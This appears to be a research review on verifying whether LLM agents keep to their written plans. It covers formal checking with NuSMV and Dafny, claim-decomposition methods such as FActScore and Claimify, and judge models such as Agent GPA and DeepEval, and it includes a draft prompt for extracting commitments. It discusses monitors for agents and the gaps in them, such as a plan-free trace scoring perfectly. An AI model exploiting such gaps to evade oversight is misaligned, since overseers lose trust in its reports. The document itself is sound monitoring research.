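Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used language models to translate plans from English into Kripke structures. A Kripke structure is a map of the states a system can be in, the permitted moves between them and the facts that hold in each state. To write one, the model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable, sets the starting values, writes each action with its preconditions and effects, and adds a stage counter to keep the actions in order. It also writes the goal as an LTL formula. NuSMV, an existing program for checking such structures, then checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

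They tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, and compared it with asking the same model directly whether the plan was valid.

| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy where there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Formal translation | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Formal translation | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

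"No verdict" mostly means that the model wrote something NuSMV could not parse. If those cases count as failures, the formal approach was right on about 34% of plans with GPT-4o and 89% with GPT-5. Without the translation, both models did better, and GPT-5 took about a third of the time. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o with the formal approach and dates from August 2025, so current models may produce fewer broken translations.

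Ramani and colleagues value the formal route because it gives a guarantee that a direct judgement lacks. But the guarantee covers the translated model, not the original plan, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The accuracy figures do not measure how often this happened, because a mistranslated plan can still receive the right verdict. For segmentation, a faithful translation matters more than the verdict, because any condition lost in translation will be missing from the list of commitments.

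A plan translated into a formal language can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying and checking agents' plans, includes a benchmark on translation into PDDL, a language that planning programs use to describe actions and goals. Only 24.8–34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning, though models are generally good at producing valid syntax. The reviewers rated the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. The review also reaches back to 2022, so older models may account for some of the failures. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a translation with valid syntax can be wrong than of how often current models make this mistake.

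### Plans written as programs

Translation errors cannot arise if the agent writes the formal plan itself. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a small programming language to write a guarded transition system, a set of stages in which conditions called guards decide what may come next. The import plan in that form would look roughly like this:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
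|---|---|---|
| Read log | Read the import log | Decide |
| Decide | None | Fix, if the schema changed; otherwise Vendor |
| Fix | Edit the mapping file | Rerun |
| Rerun | Run the import | Compare |
| Vendor | Message the vendor | Compare, or end? |
| Compare | Compare the row counts | End, if equal; otherwise? |

The question marks show where the prose doesn't specify the next move. The agent has to fill them in, and does so before it calls any tool.

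The system then checks the plan with Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about code. It makes three checks:

- Tool contracts: every call meets the tool's precondition. A payment tool might require a positive amount, for example.
- Progress: the plan can reach every stage, and at every stage at least one way forward is open. The import plan fails here, because nothing can follow if the row counts differ.
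- Policy: every possible run of the plan obeys the rules of the domain. A rule might require a check for flights already flown before any cancellation.

He and colleagues give the example of a plan to cancel an airline booking. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The policy check rejects the plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown. The planner then gets a description of the fault and tries again.

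The limit in the import plan can be written in this scheme as a policy that a test run must pass before any write to the production table. If the import itself writes to that table and the policy covers that write, the checker would reject the plan, because the plan reruns the import before any test has run. A list of separate steps would include both the rerun and the limit without showing that they conflict.

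Someone still has to translate the policies from ordinary language. He and colleagues have a model draft the formulas, then check them by hand. They go through the policy document clause by clause to make sure that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, provided the tool calls could show a breach. This protects well against losing commitments, and the effort is worthwhile because many tasks share one policy. A written plan usually serves a single run, so the same care would take far more effort per use.

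On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models, the system had no policy violations, while the best alternative complied in at most 93% of cases. For each combination of model and benchmark, its task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The perfect compliance doesn't show that the plans were correct, because a separate monitor blocks any call that would break a policy, whatever the plan contains. The system also proceeds with the best partly verified version if a plan keeps failing its checks. By default the agent can depart from the plan, so checking whether it followed the plan still requires comparing the plan with the trace, although the plan gives exact stages and conditions to compare against.

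### Models that break the form

A required format helps only if the model follows it. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve planning puzzles under constraints such as "the green door must stay locked", and to write each action in a set format. The table gives the percentage of plans that did not follow the format, for puzzles with 1, 5 and 10 constraints.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
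|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 47 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 33 / 47 |
| BabyAI | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 10 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 12 / 27 |
| Logistics | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 7 / 10 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 33 / 42 / 60 |
| Sokoban | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 36 / 45 / 96 |
| ALFWorld | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 70 / 78 / 81 | 15 / 33 / 39 |

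Mantenoglou and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the format in almost all cases. That holds for four of the five kinds of puzzle, but on ALFWorld most of its plans broke the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the format more often as the number of constraints rose in every kind of puzzle, so its plans were least readable on the most restricted tasks, where a check would be most useful. GPT-5, the newest of these 2025 models, almost never broke the format.

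When an action did not fit, the verifier replaced it with the permitted action closest in spelling. This is a reasonable way to fix a missing bracket, but it is risky when a name is wrong. If a plan mentions "door_2" and only "door_1" and "door_3" exist, both are one character away, and the verifier picks a door that the model did not name. In a list of commitments, such a repair would add a step the model never wrote, so a checker should keep the original words and flag the change.

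Simple forms are much easier for models to keep to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small 2025 model return planned steps as a plain list in JSON, a common data format, and the claims in closing reports in a similar form. Only five of 35,411 outputs were unreadable. The invented steps came from this same extraction, so well-formed output can still have the wrong content.

### Whether the form changes the plan

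An agent might plan differently, or worse, if it has to write its plan in fields or formulas instead of prose. The steps would then be easy to check, but the required format would have changed the behaviour being studied. A direct test would have the same agent plan the same tasks in both prose and the fixed format, then compare the plans and the results.

The comparison by Ramani and colleagues is indirect evidence that requiring a formal language can harm a model's reasoning. The same models judged plans less accurately when they had to write a formal model first, but the extra errors could have come from the translation instead. The models were also judging finished plans, and the requirement may affect plan writing differently.

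Small changes to a plan can greatly affect what an agent does. When Liu and colleagues added a closing phase in which the agent summarises its changes, three of the four models behaved much as before, but DeepSeek-R1 began writing tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, in 413 cases. Removing the reproduction phase led to the same fault in 349 cases. The researchers changed the content of a plan they had supplied, so their results do not show what happens when an agent must fill in a schema itself. But a change that barely affects one model can seriously disrupt another, so the results of testing a schema on one model may not hold for others.

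A compact plan can also help the agent. When Liu and colleagues repeated the four phases to the agents every five steps, all four models repaired more bugs. Repeating a long prose plan that often would take up much more of the model's context.

One compromise is to let the agent plan in prose and have another model fill in the form afterwards. This leaves the agent's planning undisturbed, but whether the form preserves the plan's conditions, hedges and limits then depends on how well the second model reads the prose.

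## Having a model rewrite the plan as single commitments

A language model can rewrite a finished plan as a list in which each item states one commitment in full. In the import plan, it can turn "rerun the import" into "if the source schema changed, the agent reruns the import", and replace "otherwise" with "if the source schema did not change". The main-verb rule lost both conditions. A model can usually also handle phrasings that no rule covers, such as "it might be worth contacting the vendor".

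Rewriting also does not change how the agent plans, and it works on plans that already exist. Unlike splitting by rules, however, it can produce different steps from the same plan, and it does not guarantee that every step is in the agent's own words.

### Where the method comes from

The technique comes from checking the facts in long answers written by language models. Such answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) split model-written biographies into atomic facts, defined as short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The original sentences were too large a unit to check because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

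The score for one response is the share of its facts that the source supports:

f(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) · Σ 𝟙[*C* supports *a*], summed over every fact *a* in *A*

Here *y* is the response, *A* is the list of atomic facts in it, and *C* is the knowledge source. The term 𝟙[…] is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of f over the prompts it answered.

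Suppose a biography reads "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, was a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in Literature." It contains four facts: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she was a physicist, and she won that prize. The first three are right, so the score is 0.75. A method that accepts or rejects whole sentences would give it 0.

In the original evaluation, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed each split as a list of facts, and human annotators revised it. Min and colleagues also built a fully automatic version, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, kept the same two steps of generating facts and then validating them.

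"One piece of information" is a loose definition, and later work tried to tighten it. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim can't be divided further without losing meaning, and it must keep enough information to avoid conflict or ambiguity with the original. It must also be verifiable and make sense without its context.

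A definition alone isn't enough to make a model split text the way people would. Zhang and colleagues had annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, then compared models' splits with theirs. Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored an F1 of only 0.2 out of 100 on exact matches when its prompt contained just the definition. Three worked examples raised this to 21, and training on 350 of the answers raised it to 41. Exact matching penalizes correct splits that are worded differently, but the trained model reached only 66 on a looser measure of similarity. Current models are much stronger, so the scores matter less than the gain from examples, which suggests that a prompt for splitting plans should include examples too.

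### Making each item stand alone

An item such as "rerun it" is short enough but useless without the sentence before it. The fix is decontextualisation, which Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) define in *Decontextualization* as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can interpret it out of context, while preserving its meaning. *Get the gist?* (2023) points out that this is more constrained than summarising. A summary may still rely on its context, whereas a decontextualised sentence needs its pronouns resolved and its omitted words restored. Choi and colleagues trained models on large amounts of annotated data to do this, but later language models can do it from a few examples in a prompt.

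Claimify, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe, puts two stages before the split. It takes an answer sentence by sentence, with some of the surrounding text as context:

1. Selection: the model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that aren't.
2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows several readings. It resolves them only if a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on one reading.
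3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into separate claims and puts implied context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify's brackets are worth copying for plans because they show readers which words the model inferred. Its treatment of ambiguity doesn't suit plans, because it drops the entire sentence, including any clear parts, when it can't settle on one reading. This is acceptable in fact-checking, where it only leaves a few claims unchecked. But if a plan checker drops "Then make sure the row counts match" because "then" could refer to either branch, it loses a commitment. It should keep both readings and mark the step as ambiguous.

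The amount of context the model gets also matters. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item reading "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be a recommendation or something a company has done. Only the line introducing the list shows which. Similarly, "Contact the vendor" is a step under the heading "Next" but not under "Options I ruled out". Most plans are short enough to give to the model in full.

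A reader often can't tell from an item alone that something is missing. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete but came from a discussion of electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation in other fields and call the claim false. They therefore test whether restoring the missing context would change the verdict. "The agent updates the mapping file" also looks complete, and the missing "if" changes the verdict only in runs where the schema stayed the same.

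### Instructions have no truth value

"The row counts match" is true or false when someone writes it. "Make sure the row counts match" is an instruction, so an agent can follow or ignore it, but it is neither true nor false. "I'll check the import log" is phrased as a statement, but no record can confirm it until after the run.

Fact-checking systems discard much of this material on purpose. Zhang and colleagues sorted 2,907 sentences by type before splitting them, and left unsplit the 64 they classed as instructions, such as "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore". Claimify's selection stage discards advice, as well as speculation about what "could" happen. Such a filter would probably remove "make sure the row counts match" and "I may need to contact the vendor" from the import plan, but keep "last night's run failed", which is a fact but doesn't commit the agent to anything.

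The usual fix is to restate each step as a claim about the finished run. A simple template, "by the end of the run …", works to some extent.

| Plan text | Restatement | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| "make sure the row counts match" | By the end of the run the row counts match. | The agent passes if the counts happen to match, even if it never compared them. |
| "I'll check the import log" | By the end of the run the agent has read the import log. | Reading the log after the repair would count. |
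| "leave the production table alone until the tests pass" | At the end of the run the production table is unchanged. | An agent that writes to it after a passing test fails. One that writes early and then undoes the change passes. |
| "otherwise I may need to contact the vendor" | By the end of the run the agent has contacted the vendor. | The trigger and the hedge are gone. |

"Make sure" in the first row is ambiguous, and better wording of the template can't fix that. It can mean to check whether the counts match or to make them match. An agent that compares the counts, finds a difference and reports it has done the first but not the second. The restatement uses the second meaning without any sign that the original was ambiguous.

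The limit on the production table needs a different template because it applies to part of the run, not to its final state. It can be restated as "the agent did not write to the production table before a passing test result". A model should therefore decide whether a step is an action, a result or a limit before restating it.

Restating can also turn a prediction into a commitment. If the agent had written "the rerun should take about ten minutes", the template would produce a checkable claim about how long the import took, even though the agent was only predicting that duration. Predictions and commitments look the same once they are restated as claims about the finished run, so the model has to select the commitments before it restates them.

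The FActScore formula could be applied to a restated plan, with the steps as *A* and the trace as *C*, but Min and colleagues make three assumptions that don't fit plans well. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, but Oota and colleagues' two readers often disagreed about whether a run had followed its plan. They give every fact equal weight, so reading a log would count as much as protecting a production table. They also assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, but the agent's messages in a trace can conflict with the logged calls.

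The formula also measures only precision, so a model may score higher by stating fewer facts, as Min and colleagues note. By the same logic, an agent whose whole plan is "check the import log" can get a perfect score.

### Keeping the trigger, order and strength

FActScore counts each fact separately, as if the facts didn't depend on each other. But even in biographies, annotators marked some facts as irrelevant because they depended on an earlier fact that turned out to be unsupported. The parts of a plan depend on each other far more, as the two branches of the import plan show.

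*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) offers a better structure, though it was designed for facts. It stores a core statement of subject, relation and object, and attaches qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause and sequence. In the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the core is France's population, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. For a plan, the core could be "the agent reruns the import", with qualifiers for its trigger (the source schema changed), its order (after the mapping file update) and its strength (firm).

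The scoring that goes with this structure would not suit plans. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger count the core as one unit and each qualifier as another, so that a wrong year doesn't cancel an otherwise correct claim. Under this rule, an agent that reran the import before fixing the mapping file would get partial credit, even though the rerun probably failed again. Partial credit makes even less sense for a limit such as not writing to the production table before the tests pass, because an agent that writes early breaks the step completely.

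The model can also look for these links before it splits anything. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the model first finds the verifiable part of a sentence and makes it self-contained. It then names the relations the sentence expresses, such as time, cause, comparison and negation, before writing the separate claims. The model completes all four stages in one call.

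A model can identify the relation between two events and still leave it out of the rewritten claim. One of their printed examples concerns a woman who lived privately after her son's birth and "later married in 1970". The model correctly noted the time sequence but dropped "later" from the claim, writing "Lina Medina married in 1970". Little is lost, because the date still places the event. A plan that reads "update the mapping file and later rerun the import" has no dates, so dropping "later" would remove the order altogether. Order therefore needs its own field, which a program can check for blanks.

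### A prompt for plans

The prompt below is an outline that combines these stages with the record described at the start. A working version would also need a few worked examples.

> You will receive text that an agent wrote. List the commitments in it.
>
> 1. Copy the plan, meaning the passages about what the agent intends to do in this run. Leave out reports of finished work and descriptions of other people's plans. If no plan remains, return an empty list.
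> 2. Keep every clause that may bind the agent to do something, bring something about or avoid something. Keep hedged clauses. Leave out facts, reasons and predictions.
> 3. Replace words such as "it", "there" and "otherwise" with what they refer to, using only the text. Put inferred words in square brackets. If two readings remain plausible, give both.
> 4. Separate two commitments if the agent could keep one and break the other. Repeat any shared condition or negation in each.
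> 5. Give each commitment's type (action, result or limit), trigger, order and strength. Write "not stated" for any that the text does not specify.
> 6. Quote the exact words behind each commitment and its trigger.
> 7. Delete any commitment that its quoted words do not support. Then reread the plan and add any commitment you missed.

The prompt in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* already forbids inferred steps. The version here mainly adds fields that keep each step's conditions, and the source words for each step. The source words make it possible to test whether the model inferred any steps.

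A correct answer for the import plan, worked out by hand, would look like this:

| Step and type | Trigger | Order | Strength | Source words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent checks the import log to find out why last night's [import] run failed (action) | None | Not stated | Firm | "I'll check the import log to find out why last night's run failed" |
| 2. The agent updates the mapping file (action) | The source schema changed | [After 1] | Firm | "If the source schema changed, I'll update the mapping file" |
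| 3. The agent reruns the import (action) | The source schema changed | After 2 | Firm | "If the source schema changed, I'll … rerun the import" |
| 4. The agent contacts the vendor (action) | The source schema did not change | [After 1] | Hedged: "may need to" | "If the source schema changed … otherwise I may need to contact the vendor" |
| 5. The row counts match [which counts: not stated] (result) | Two readings: none, or the source schema changed | Two readings: after whichever branch applies, or after 3 | Firm | "Then make sure the row counts match" |
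| 6. The agent does not [write to] the production table (limit) | None | From the start until the tests pass | Firm | "leave the production table alone until the tests pass" |

The brackets in step 6 show that "write to" is the model's interpretation of "leave alone." The phrase could also forbid reading the table, but that is less plausible because the agent may have to query it to compare the row counts. The test run isn't on the list because the agent never stated that it would run the tests.

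A program can do part of the final check without a model. It can search the plan for the words each step quotes and reject any step whose quotation isn't there. It can also highlight the parts of the plan that no step quotes, so a reviewer can look there for lost commitments. It can't detect a step that goes beyond what its quotation supports, so a person or a second model has to compare each step with the words it quotes.

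### Typical errors and how often they occur

The table gives the error rates most relevant to this method. Only the last row comes from agents' plans. The other rows come from studies that tested biographies and long factual answers but not plans.

| Error | Text and method | Share of items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text does not support the claim | Search-based answers; four methods using GPT-4o | 0.8–10.9% | Metropolitansky and Larson |
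| The text does not support the claim | Biographies; three methods using Qwen3.5-397B | 0.4–0.9% | Liu, Thoma and Rettinger |
| The text does not support the claim | Long answers on varied topics; the same three methods | 1.5–9.4% | Liu, Thoma and Rettinger |
| Restoring missing context changes the verdict | Search-based answers; four methods using GPT-4o | 11.5–13.5% | Metropolitansky and Larson |
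| A qualifier is in the wrong place or has the wrong label | Biographies and long answers; TriQua only | 1.1–2.2% | Liu, Thoma and Rettinger |
| A claim repeats another from the same sentence | Search-based answers; four methods using GPT-4o | 0.6% | Metropolitansky and Larson |
| The step is not in the plan | Coding agents' prose plans; a small 2025 model | 19% | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |

Invented steps were far more common in the plans than unsupported claims were in factual text. Part of the gap probably comes from the smaller model, and part from the judges. People checked the steps from plans, while models judged nearly all the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson's judge gave a different label from their own on five of 80 claims. In at least three of those cases, it accepted a claim they had rejected, so the lowest rates in the table may be too low. Plans also create a risk of invented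 steps that biographies don't, because a description of a fix is easy to misread as an intention to make it.

Asking a model for self-contained items can cause it to invent details. VeriScore, a method that keeps modifiers in its claims, left the fewest references unresolved in Liu, Thoma and Rettinger's tests, but it sometimes added context that wasn't in the source. In an example from Magomere and colleagues, VeriScore turned a sentence about Harrison Ford's parents into the claim that his father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. The same kind of error in a plan would attach the right action to the wrong file. A method can also have a low invention rate because it leaves things out. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, the text supported 99.2% of VeriScore's claims, but those claims covered only 56% of the checkable content.

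No study here measured how often a model drops a condition. The closest figure is the 11.5–13.5% of claims whose verdict changed when Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context. Some of those changes may have come from the web search, since they retrieved evidence separately for each version of a claim. A plan checker would avoid that problem because it uses one fixed trace for both versions. But a condition like "if the source schema changed" matters more to a plan than most background details do to a factual claim. The figure for misused qualifiers is little help in estimating lost conditions, because that test examined only qualifiers that were present.

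There is no measured rate for lost negation either. Magomere and colleagues include negation among the relations their model should identify, but don't report separately how often it survives. Even careful people can easily make this mistake. An example in Claimify's published prompt adds context to "Other agencies decreased their deficit" but changes "decreased" to "increased". In a plan, dropping the "not" from "do not write to the production table" turns the most important limit into an instruction to break it. Requiring the model to label limits separately gives a reviewer a short list of steps to compare with the original wording.

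Duplicates look rare at 0.6%, but that count may include only claims with identical wording. When Magomere and colleagues had people look for claims that overlap in meaning, they found some in almost every list produced with FActScore's prompt. From the sentence about Harrison Ford's birth, the small model they used produced the claims that he was born in 1942, in July 1942 and on July 13, and that 1942 is a year. A plan could similarly yield "the agent opens the log", "the agent reads the log" and "the import log exists". An agent that keeps four of five steps scores 80%, but if the list contains one of the kept steps three times, the same run scores six out of seven, or 86%.

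## Whether to split the plan at all, and how finely

Rules, fixed forms and rewriting can all lose or distort a plan's commitments when they turn it into a list. In whole-plan judging, a judge model grades the trace directly against the original plan text, without a list.

### The case for leaving the plan whole

A judge that reads the whole import plan sees "otherwise" next to its "if", so nobody has to copy the condition into each step. It doesn't rely on an extracted list, which could include steps that aren't in the plan. It can also give more weight to the steps that matter more, unlike a score that counts every step equally.

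These advantages depend on the judge reading the plan well. If the judge overlooks the last clause of the import plan, it won't check the limit on the production table. The same thing happens when a list of steps omits that limit, but the omission is easier to find because someone can inspect the list. A reader also can't tell from a score of 2 out of 3 which commitment the agent broke.

*Plan Adherence* is a metric in DeepEval, a toolkit for testing language-model applications. A model extracts the task and the plan from the agent's trace, compares them with the agent's actions and returns a score. By default, the score ranges from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.5. In strict mode, the score is 1 for perfect adherence and 0 for anything less. An agent whose trace contains no plan gets a perfect score of 1.

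The grading instructions have to define what following a plan means, and different judges use different definitions. Suppose the agent repairs the import as planned but also restarts a stuck database connection, which the plan never mentioned. Oota and colleagues tell their judge to ignore extra actions unless they replace or block a planned one. One of DeepEval's modes scores the agent on three questions, and the one about actions outside the plan counts for a quarter of the score. The agent could therefore lose no points for the harmless restart under the first judge and up to 25 out of 100 under the second.

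The bottom of the scale varies too. Oota and colleagues give 1 out of 3 to a run that follows only a small portion of its plan. Jia and colleagues give 0 to a run that omitted, reordered or replaced several planned steps. An agent that completed three steps out of eight would probably get a 1 from the first judge and a 0 from the second.

### What the Agent GPA judges found

The best-documented test of a whole-plan judge is Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action), a framework by Jia and colleagues. It uses several judges, one for plan adherence and others for criteria such as plan quality, tool choice and wasted effort.

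They tested the judges on traces from a research agent that answers questions by searching the web. Its manager agent writes a plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, makes up to four tool calls and then revises that plan. The test set contained 59 traces, in which experts had already marked 281 errors. The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

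The plan-adherence judge works as follows:

1. It finds the first plan and any later revisions, and copies them out.
2. It notes each departure from the plan in force at that point in the run.
3. It cites the part of the trace that shows each departure.
4. It gives one score from 0 to 3.

In one of the prompt's examples of a departure, a search agent planned to check every page of a list of conference papers but gave its final answer without doing so.

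Under the instructions, "Adherence is judged step-by-step" and leaving out a required sub-task always counts as a failure, whatever its effect on the final answer. The judge therefore has to find the planned steps itself, and it loses much of its freedom to weigh which ones mattered. The scale is also coarse, because only the scores 0 and 3 have their own descriptions, while 1 and 2 share one. An agent that skipped the import log and an agent that wrote to production too early could both get a middle score.

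The main result compares the whole set of judges with a single judge that looked for every kind of error at once. The single judge came in two versions, with and without a description of how the agent works.

| | Set of judges | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 267 of 281 (95.0%) | At best 154 of 281 (54.8%) |
| Errors located in the trace | 241 of 281 (85.8%) | At best 138 of 281 (49.1%) |
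| Medium-impact errors found | 96.8% | 41.4–44.2% |
| Low-impact errors found | 80.7% | 22.8–29.8% |

This compares several judges with one, not split plans with unsplit ones. No condition used a list of steps fixed in advance. The set of judges also had several chances to detect each error, and its prompts included one or two worked examples from similar traces, which the single judge apparently lacked. The result is good evidence for asking about one kind of fault at a time, but little evidence on whether to divide the plan.

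The plan-adherence judge caught 58 of the 65 errors that annotators had classed as departures from a plan, a recall of 0.892. Its precision was only 0.523. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a count that covers only the 281 marked errors. On that reading, the judge flagged 111 of them, including 53 that annotators had classed solely as other kinds of error. The low precision would then come from flagging errors that other judges are meant to catch, and wouldn't measure how often the judge reports a departure where the agent did nothing wrong.

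The judge's score matched the human score on 51 of the 59 traces (86.4%) after Jia and colleagues merged the two middle grades. Cohen's κ was 0.77, compared with 0.35 between the two people who read household plans for Oota and colleagues. The research traces may have been easier to score, since their plans carry labels and the search agent makes few calls between revisions. Also, one person assigned the human scores and a second checked them, so they show less disagreement than two independent readers might have.

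The judge also gave similar scores when it graded the same trace five times. Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.827. This measures stability rather than accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

The least stable judge in the set, which graded plan quality, had an α of 0.628. An automatic search for better instructions raised its α to 0.814. Jia and colleagues report that the instructions it found often had finer-grained grading rules and more explicit criteria. Dividing up the grading criteria may therefore make a judge more repeatable even when it grades the plan as a whole.

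### Experiments on splitting claims

Fact-checking researchers have directly compared split and unsplit text. A claim is roughly equivalent to a restated plan, and its evidence to the plan's trace, although a claim has no triggers or limits and its evidence is usually much shorter than a trace.

The best size for a claim seems to depend on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured size as

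atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four facts has 2. The researchers started with single facts that people had extracted from model-written biographies. They repeatedly merged these in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts, and also split them into near-empty pieces such as "String exists", where *The String* is a book of poems. They then gave claims of each size to three small models, using three ways of prompting each, and measured a model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

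The number of facts per piece at which a model was most confident depended on both the model and the prompt. When the models could look up evidence, Llama3-8B was most confident with one fact per piece, an instruction-trained Llama-7B with two, and a specially trained T5-3B with four. Splitting into the smallest possible facts was therefore not always best.

Lu and colleagues then trained a program to decide, after each cut, whether to cut again, and rewarded it when the checking model became more confident. On claims of two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 over existing ways of splitting. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on average, but only for claims from Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, accuracy was lower than with every other method tested. With evidence lookup, for example, it was 0.652, against 0.809 to 0.887 for the others. So a plan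 checker shouldn't choose its step size by the matching model's confidence alone. The checking models in the study are also small and old, so the sizes that worked best for them are no guide to what works best for current models.

The evidence that accompanies each piece also matters. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. People judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their judgement. Under five conditions, Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then decided whether the original rumours were true or false. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for true claims and for false ones.

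| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each sub-claim comes with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The last row supports this with a statistically significant gain of 0.063 over the unsplit claim, but the model had been told which sub-claims were true. Without those verdicts, matching the evidence to each sub-claim gave the lowest score in the table. A plan checker doesn't know in advance which steps the agent followed, so 0.627 is more an upper limit than an expected score.

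The researchers also replaced the correct verdicts with ones produced by Qwen3-14B. On a smaller test set, the score was 0.596 when each sub-claim had its own evidence and 0.434 when all the evidence followed each one. Wrong verdicts did much more damage in the second arrangement. The smaller set has no score for unsplit claims, so the study doesn't show whether splitting still helped with the model's verdicts.

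Splitting did not help on two other collections, which had no separate evidence for each sub-claim. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims from many fields and from 0.737 to 0.725 on claims about COVID-19, though the second drop could be due to chance.

Matching evidence to a step in a plan means finding the relevant part of the trace. This is easy for "update the mapping file", which corresponds to one or more edits. It doesn't work for "leave the production table alone until the tests pass", because the evidence that the agent kept to this limit is every action before the first passing test. A checker that gives the judge only a few relevant lines per step would have to treat limits like this separately.

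### Keeping small units together

TriQua is meant to keep units small without losing their context. It stores each fact as a core statement with qualifiers attached. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger first compared its scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Each score is the share of a biography that the evidence supports, so an error of 0.08 means the method was off by 8 percentage points on average.

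| Way of counting | Average error |
|---|---|
| TriQua, core and qualifiers counted separately | 0.0821 |
| RefChecker, separate three-part statements | 0.0847 |
| VeriScore, sentences that keep their modifiers | 0.0895 |
| TriQua, each statement and its qualifiers counted as one | 0.0920 |

These figures come from the largest Qwen model in the study. TriQua also had the smallest error with the other four models, but there it beat the sentence-based method by about one percentage point or less. The human scores were shares of small facts, which favours any method that also counts in small units. The test shows which method best reproduces a fine-grained human count, without establishing that such a count is the right target.

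A second test included unsplit claims as well as split ones. Models had to decide whether the evidence supplied with each of 1,590 short claims supported it. All five models got their best overall score when they checked the claims whole. The margin was tiny with the largest Qwen model, at 86.22 against 85.91 for TriQua. With the next largest, the scores were 87.59 and 83.46.

The difference came mainly from supported claims that TriQua rejected. TriQua checks every part of a claim and rejects the whole claim if any part fails. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger examined 50 cases in which the official answer and the whole-claim check were both "supported" but TriQua's was "not supported". In 20 of them, TriQua had been too strict, for example by refusing a reasonable paraphrase. In 23, the whole-claim check had missed a flaw in the original claim, such as an exaggeration or a detail that the evidence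 didn't support.

Both results are relevant to plans, because a strict check of every part will fail some agents that did what they wrote, while a reading of the whole can miss a small part that went wrong. In the import plan, a small part contains the limit on the production table. These experiments give no good reason to split a short plan when the user needs only one overall verdict. Splitting is easier to justify when the user needs to know which commitment the agent broke.

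### How step size changes the score

Suppose an agent keeps every step of its plan, and the program that matches steps to the trace recognises each kept step with probability *p*. If the program's errors are independent and the run passes only when all *n* steps match, then

P(pass) = *p*ⁿ

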